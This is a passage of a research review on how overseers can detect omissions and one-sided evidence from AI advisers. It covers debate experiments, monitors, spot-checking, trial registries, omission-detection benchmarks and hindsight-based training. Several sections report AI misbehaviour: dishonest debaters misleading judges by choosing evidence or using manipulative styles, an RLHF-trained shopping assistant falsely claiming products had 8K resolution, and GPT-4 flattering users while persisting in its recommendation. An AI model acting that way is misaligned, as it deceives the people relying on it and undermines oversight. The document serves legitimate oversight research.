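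"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply supplies a fact that the previous one left out. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster passport service.

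The example also shows how debate can bring out a missing option. Because the question is open, Bob can beat a poor suggestion by naming a better place. Similarly, a debater asked "What should we do about the dam?" could win by proposing removal, but a debater asked which of two repairs to fund couldn't propose it without departing from the question.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, three each, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to reveal.

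The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible false digits in separate games. With four pixels in total instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

These figures come from games in which the dishonest debater had to commit to a digit at the start. When it could wait and choose the wrong digit that best fit the revealed pixels, the six-pixel figure fell to 74.4%. A board could apply the same rule by making each adviser state its position before the evidence is presented.

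The dishonest debater could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the debaters could reveal only the bright pixels that formed the digit. The honest debater could not point to a dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. Similarly, if two advisers can cite only inspections that took place, neither can show the board that nobody inspected the spillway.

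This result is now mainly of historical interest. It involved no language and no people, and the debaters were search programs that could try out their moves on the judge. The experiment compared debate with random pixels, which favour neither debater. Measuring how much the honest debater corrected a misleading selection would have required a version in which the dishonest debater chose all six pixels.

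### Debates in words

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) came closer to making that comparison. Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories they could not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters, most of them students from a university debating team, could read the stories and supported their arguments with short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In some sessions, two debaters argued for opposite answers. In others, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

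Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with a single adviser. The researchers attributed 52% of the single-adviser errors to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, or about 14 wrong verdicts in every 100 sessions. An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. But in 46% of the errors in debates, the honest debater, who had read the whole story, still missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the errors, the judge had stopped too early, for instance right after changing her mind, before anyone could respond to her reasons.

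Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 played the debaters, possibly because it was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving. Debate did better in an experiment with a much newer model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft in the 1970s or only supported exploratory research. In total, 507 people took part in their experiments. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

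People who read a debate gave the right answer 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The opponent seems to have made a real difference, though the two groups started from different levels, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, of whom 74% were right.

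AI judges gained much less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, a debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, while a single adviser raised it from 11% to 21%. Stronger judges might do better, but a developer who replaces human judges with cheaper AI judges shouldn't assume that debate will bring the same benefits.

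Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't test for shared blind spots. They wrote both answers in advance and made sure that one was true, so one debater always had a true answer to defend. This kind of experiment can't reveal cases where neither copy of a model would think of the right answer. The researchers also told the debaters to keep to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started to agree. A model that is reluctant to lie may also be easier to beat than one that has learned to win.

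### Does the stronger argument deserve to win?

Even when both sides know the same facts, the judge has to decide whose account of them is better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily style can affect that decision. In debates about four detective stories, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts. In most of the debates, one side argued manipulatively, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely too heavily on information they meet early. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named a culprit.

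The manipulative styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which styles work.

This experiment varied how the debaters argued and did not test whether an opponent would bring up an omitted fact. It may also overstate the effect of style in a real debate, for two reasons. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge and pushed none the other way. They also rewrote the manipulative side's speeches without changing the opponent's, so the opponent could not reply to the fallacies or ask what the jargon meant.

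A reply might have helped, because participants who noticed which side was being manipulative chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulative side. An opponent who says "that is a false choice" could help more people identify it.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and only 41% when it spoke second. The order never changed within a story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may simply have been easier. If the groups were about the same size, judges were right roughly 52% of the time overall, hardly better than guessing. Hearing both sides doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell which is right, although the researchers made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious.

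Jargon and length are partly matters of wording, so a framing check might catch some of their influence on these verdicts. A checker could rewrite both sides' arguments in plain language at similar length and see whether the verdict changes. Debate could complement this check by letting an opponent supply missing facts, which rewording can't do.

Research on political framing suggests that an argument's strength matters more than how often it is repeated. Druckman's 2004 experiments with opposing wordings used equivalence framings, but political opponents usually compete through emphasis. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman argued that earlier experiments exaggerated the importance of framing, because most of them showed people a single frame or none. For their own experiments, they used a strong and a weak frame on each side of two issues (limits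 on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally) and randomly assigned people to different combinations.

Competition between frames changed their effect but did not eliminate it. A strong frame could prevail even when people heard more frames from the weaker side. This eases the worry that a presenter could win by flooding the judge with poor arguments, which an AI system could produce very easily.

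But "strong" here means persuasive, and a frame can be persuasive for bad reasons. A warning about violence at a rally might persuade people because violence is likely, or only because it is easy to picture. People disagree about values as well as facts on questions like these, so there is no agreed right answer to show whether the better frame won. The detective stories do have right answers, and some of the persuasive power there came from style. If the board sides with the stronger case, it needs a reason to believe that what makes a case strong also makes it true. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence made them more accurate, but it would be easy to test whether asking judges to look for it helps.

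### When the opponent knows a claim is false but can't show why

Irving and colleagues explain how a judge can settle a dispute that is too large for her to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split her total, and she says that 15 are in the first half and 11 in the second. Bob knows that the second half has only 10, so he challenges the 11 and asks her to split it again. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, such as 91. The judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13, so she can rule against Alice without counting the primes.

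In theory this lets a judge with limited time settle extremely hard questions, if both debaters play perfectly. But Bob has to know at each step which half contains the error. Sometimes a debater has good evidence that a conclusion is false but still can't find the mistake in the argument for it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose an adviser argues that a dam is safe in 1,000 steps, all of them necessary and one of them wrong. The opponent has seen water seeping through the foundations and is fairly sure the conclusion is false. If the opponent has time to examine 20 steps chosen at random, it has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. If all 20 are sound, the board may well decide that the adviser has won. The adviser might not know where the mistake is either, so it needn't have lied about any step.

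In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that, according to Carro and colleagues, aims to mitigate this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of them a probability, so it doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover can then challenge a probability it considers wrong, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. In the dam example, an estimator that expects about one mistake in the argument's 1,000 steps could give each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. If mistakes are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being free of mistakes.

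The proposal is theoretical, and its guarantee requires that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument with 1,000 necessary steps fails this requirement. Raising the probability that each step is correct from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance that the whole argument is sound from 37% to 90%, and nobody could reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99% by inspecting a step. The board may do better to insist on a safety case that still holds if any one of its steps is wrong.

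## Which other checks can find what was left out?

The water board can look for the six missing inspections without hiring an opponent. It could ask more people to read the report, inspect the dam itself, demand a list of every inspection, run software that looks for gaps, or wait to see how the repair turns out. These checks differ mainly in whether they give the board evidence that the adviser didn't choose.

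### More judges reading the same evidence

Asking several people, the usual remedy for one person's mistakes, can make a wrong judgement more likely if they all rely on the same misleading report. If each of five judges has an independent 30% chance of approving an unsound plan, a majority will approve it only 16% of the time. That rises to 84% if the report is misleading enough to give each judge a 70% chance of approving.

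Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested AI judges on misleading evidence of this kind. The judges read social-media posts about real news events. Each post was consistent with the source material, but together they suggested a rumour that none of them established. In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of an attack and later reported his death, and the AI judge concluded that he was the first person killed.

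All 1,090 rumours were labelled false or unverified in the original dataset. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of them. When five judges voted, the majority accepted 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the group of models. Another AI judge, which reviewed the posts along with the five judges' reports, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The additional judges helped little because they all worked from the same posts. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku but none of today's strongest systems, which might do better.

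Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor as a defence. It classifies each post separately, by whether the post would establish the claim if accurate or only make it more plausible. For example, reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals make it more plausible that an airport has closed, but an official closure notice would establish it. If the posts strongly promote a claim but none would establish it, the monitor warns the judge.

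The researchers tried this with four models on 158 rumours and 80 claims that were not rumours. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When they replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated new posts, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

Some of this gain may come from caution alone. Only the models that received warnings could answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour. A judge that rejected every claim would have scored 66%, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the fictional version and lower on the original. The monitor also found direct support for only 39% of the claims that were not rumours, so it may warn judges about many true claims.

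In the dam case, the monitor would probably flag the adviser's four favourable inspections, because no single inspection establishes that a plan is sound. But it would also flag an honest record of 27 favourable inspections out of 30 for the same reason. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to conclusions that rest on several pieces of evidence together. Even then, it would only test whether the evidence shown supports the conclusion, not how the adviser picked that evidence.

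### Letting the judge choose what to inspect

A board that inspects the dam gets evidence from outside the report, but it can rarely inspect everything. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) worked out how a judge should use a single check when the presenter knows everything and always wants approval.

In the main example, a worker has had two jobs, and his performance in each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An employer wants to hire him if the two scores add up to at least 1, but has time to contact only one of his previous employers.

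- If she ignores what the worker claims, she can do no better than check one job and hire him if he scored at least 1/2. She makes the wrong decision 1/4 of the time.
- If she lets the worker pick the job, and hires him only if he scored at least 2/3 in it, she is wrong 1/6 of the time.

Under the better rule, she wrongly rejects some workers who did fairly well in both jobs. She also wrongly hires some who did very well in the first job and badly in the second, or the reverse. Each of these three groups fills a right triangle with two sides of 1/3 on a square graph of the two scores. Each triangle has an area of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18, so the total error rate is 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule has a lower one.

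A judge can do better by letting an interested party choose the check. The worker knows which job went better, and the employer can use that knowledge if she sets a higher standard to allow for his choice. The water board could likewise invite the adviser to present its best evidence and hold it to a higher standard than evidence picked at random.

Some errors are unavoidable with only one check. Suppose a plan is safe only if both the foundations and the spillway are sound, and the adviser always claims that they are. If the board checks the foundations, it will approve a plan with sound foundations and a bad spillway. If it checks the spillway, it will approve one with a sound spillway and bad foundations. If it refuses without checking, it will reject a good plan. Whatever rule it follows, its chances of error on these three plans add up to at least 1.

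The board can make fewer mistakes by choosing at random which part of a plan to check. Suppose the plan has three parts, each equally likely to be sound or unsound, and is acceptable if at least two are sound. The board asks the adviser to name two sound parts, then checks one of them at random. An adviser whose plan has only one sound part must also name an unsound one, and the board will catch it half the time. Across all eight combinations, the board is wrong 19% of the time. The best rule without randomness is wrong 25% of the time.

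Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the judge knows what there is to check. A spot check can't find omissions if the adviser wrote the list. If the board picks three inspections from the four in the adviser's report, all three will be favourable. If it has a list of all ten and reads three at random, the chance that all three are favourable is 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or about 3%, so it will almost certainly discover that something is wrong.

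People may also learn less from their own research than the theory suggests. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their initial view, saw GPT-4's answer, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right.

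After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But they were right only 73% to 74% of the time, depending on the group, while GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. They would have done about as well by agreeing with GPT-4 every time.

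Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which is a reason to be somewhat more confident in its answer. If a search has a 40% chance of exposing a wrong answer and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence from 75% to 83%. If it has only a 10% chance of exposing a wrong answer, confidence should rise to just 77%. When someone who isn't a surgeon spends twenty minutes researching surgery, the chance may well be closer to 10%.

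Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for how to research whether its answer was right, but these didn't help overall. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods on people without specialist knowledge. Dam engineers might do better, but a board that overrates its own research could still become more confident in a bad plan.

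Questioning the adviser is an even less independent check. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics in favour of it. When they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept to its conclusion, and when they challenged it further, it used a wider range of arguments. Walsh advises, among other things, checking facts outside the chat. For the water board, that would mean getting the inspection records from the engineers instead of asking the adviser whether it left anything out.

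GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may change their answers more readily. Even so, their replies wouldn't be independent evidence, because the adviser would still be choosing what to tell the board.

### A complete list made in advance

A board can draw its spot checks from a trustworthy list only if someone records each inspection before knowing the result. The best-known example is in medicine, where drug companies must register a trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beforehand if they want to use it to support an application in the United States. The FDA therefore has files on trials that never appear in a journal.

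*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared those files with the published articles and found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

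Someone who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs' average benefit looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. In the full record, the drugs still worked better than a placebo, so selective publication exaggerated a real effect.

The articles on the 11 misreported trials generally left out or played down the result that the trial was designed to measure.

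Public registration later made such gaps easier for outsiders to find. From 2005, leading medical journals would publish a trial only if researchers had publicly registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law required companies to register many trials and post their results.

In 2022, Turner and colleagues published an update covering 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive and 15 negative. Journals accurately reported all of the positive trials and seven of the negative ones, a much larger share of negative trials than the three out of 36 for the older drugs. The newer drugs' measured advantage over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap half as large as the one for the older drugs.

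This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that registration caused the improvement. The update covered only four drugs, and attitudes to publication were changing at the same time. More than half of the negative trials were still missing from the journals or misreported. A public list helps people find omissions only if someone compares it with what appears in print.

A similar system for AI advisers could take little work to set up. If the adviser runs its simulations on a computer that someone else controls, that computer can log each one as it starts. Even the number of entries would show the board how many results the adviser had left out.

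The log can't include a test that nobody ran, so the board itself has to notice if no one simulated an earthquake. An adviser that chooses the tests can also comply fully and still mislead the board, like the prosecutor who chose a crude test and reported every result. The adviser might also try out its simulations elsewhere and log only the ones it expects to go well.

A complete record can also be too long to read. A board with ten thousand simulation results will want a summary, and if the adviser writes it, the adviser again chooses what the board sees.

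### Software that looks for gaps

The board could have another AI model compare the adviser's summary with the full record. This is harder for language models than it sounds. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

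The score ran from 0 to 100 and penalised both missed lines and false alarms. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on computer code. When the researchers instead inserted unrelated lines into poems and code, the three models they tested scored at least 86.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to relate pieces of text to each other. A removed line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing for the model to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. The board can't use placeholders to find omissions, because it would already need to know where the gaps were.

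An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line in these documents. Comparing a summary with a record is different because the summary uses other words and should leave most things out. The models in this test are also more than a year old.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the board's problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors now use AI systems that listen to a consultation and write the medical note. In three published audits, omissions accounted for 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The researchers took notes they had checked against a transcript of the consultation, then made versions with one fact removed, added or altered. AI judges read the transcript and scored each note.

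The eight judge designs gave a note with added or altered content a lower score than the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge several times and having software optimise the instructions all failed to make the judges usable.

The researchers got better results when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. They suggest that a model can search the note for a particular fact, but "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing to look up. A version with a separate check for each fact flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively, though it also gave the model more room to reason than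 the ordinary judges had.

Even the higher detection rate leaves a lot of doubt about whether a particular note omits something. If 10% of notes had an omission like those in the test, a note that the single prompt flagged would have about a 40% chance of being one of them, and a note it didn't flag would still have a 7% chance.

Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note. Such a gap may be harmless in some notes, but not if a doctor reads only that section. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-written messages caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of other errors. People may therefore be no worse at noticing omissions than other mistakes, but they still miss most of them.

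All of these tests supplied the full record. Without that record, a model has to work out what the report should contain. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of task. In one experiment, models saw a short list of words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The largest model scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged words one at a time, but only 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit. When models reviewed lists containing planted errors, they noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

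Most of these models answered without reasoning first. Letting GPT-5.1 reason almost eliminated the gap between judging and listing when the rule was simple. But reasoning didn't help it write tests for programs from a prose description, where no simple rule determines what to include.

Listing everything a dam report should cover is more like writing those tests. People struggle with it too, as the mechanics did when a diagram left out the ignition system. A checklist based on past dam failures would be a better starting point than a list from one model's memory, but it would miss any danger that has never caused a failure.

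### Judging after the consequences are known

The board could also wait to judge the adviser until it knows how the repair turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training AI systems. Ordinary RLHF collects ratings before the consequences are known, which is how the shopping assistant could earn high ratings for misleading advice. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the paper's alternative, the person or model giving the rating first sees a simulated outcome of the decision.

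1. A customer talks to the AI assistant and decides what to buy.
2. Another AI model simulates what happens next, for example whether the product has the feature the customer wanted.
3. The customer rates the assistant after seeing this outcome.
4. Training rewards the assistant according to that rating.

The simulation doesn't rely on the assistant's claims to determine what happens, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by describing a product more favourably. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

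They scored the purchase of a suitable product by dividing the price of the cheapest suitable one by the price the customer paid. Of the vacuum cleaners described earlier, the suitable one at $302 would score 1, and the other suitable one, at $363, would score 302/363, or 0.83. Buying nothing would score 0, and buying the $268 cleaner would score −1 if it lacked the filter.

Ordinary RLHF raised customers' satisfaction during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, whereas hindsight training raised both. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The assistant trained with ordinary RLHF claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight admitted that none did. The training used simulated customers and small models, but the researchers also report that hindsight training improved both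 satisfaction and outcomes for real people.

A customer can find out within a day whether a television has the right resolution, but finding out whether a dam repair is sound takes much longer. Suppose a sound repair has a 0.1% chance of failing each year and an unsound one has a 1% chance. A board that starts 50% sure its repair is sound should be only 51% sure after five years without a failure, and about 55% sure after twenty. Almost all the unsound repairs would still be standing when the board rated its adviser.

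Feedback from a dam failure can improve advice about the next dam, but it comes too late to protect the people below the one that failed. Hindsight is more useful for decisions that the board makes often and can reverse, such as how frequently to service the pumps.

Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the simulation has to include whatever the adviser left out. The researchers could do this in the shop because they had a table of each product's true features, but nobody has such a table for a dam. If the simulation doesn't include the crack in the foundations, the repair will hold in every simulated future, and the adviser will get a good rating for a report that omitted the crack.

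Even in hindsight, people can also miss that they asked the wrong question. A board that chose between two repairs to a dam will learn how its chosen repair performed, but not what would have happened if it had removed the dam.

### Comparing the checks

Two of the checks in the table, using a second presenter and asking other questions, come from earlier sections. No study has tested all of these checks on all four problems, so the entries are judgements based on how each check works and the evidence so far.

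| Check | Omitted fact or option | One-sided selection of results | Misleading emphasis | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More judges reading the same report | Only if one already knows what is missing | Rarely | Sometimes, if they read it in different orders | Only if someone objects to the question |
| Monitor for direct support | No | Sometimes, but with many false alarms | Sometimes | No |
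| Inspection by the judge | Yes, if she knows where to look | Yes, if she samples from a complete list | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Complete record made in advance | Yes, for tests that someone ran | Yes | Partly, if it states in advance which result matters most | No |
| AI comparison with the full record | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Rating after the outcome | Yes, if the harm appears soon | Yes, if the harm appears soon | Yes, if the harm appears soon | Rarely, because she sees only the chosen option |
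| Second presenter | Yes, if the opponent knows it and gains by revealing it | Yes, if the opponent has the other results | Often | Only if the question is open |
| Asking other questions | Sometimes brings out a missing option | No | Sometimes | Yes, if someone thinks of the right question |
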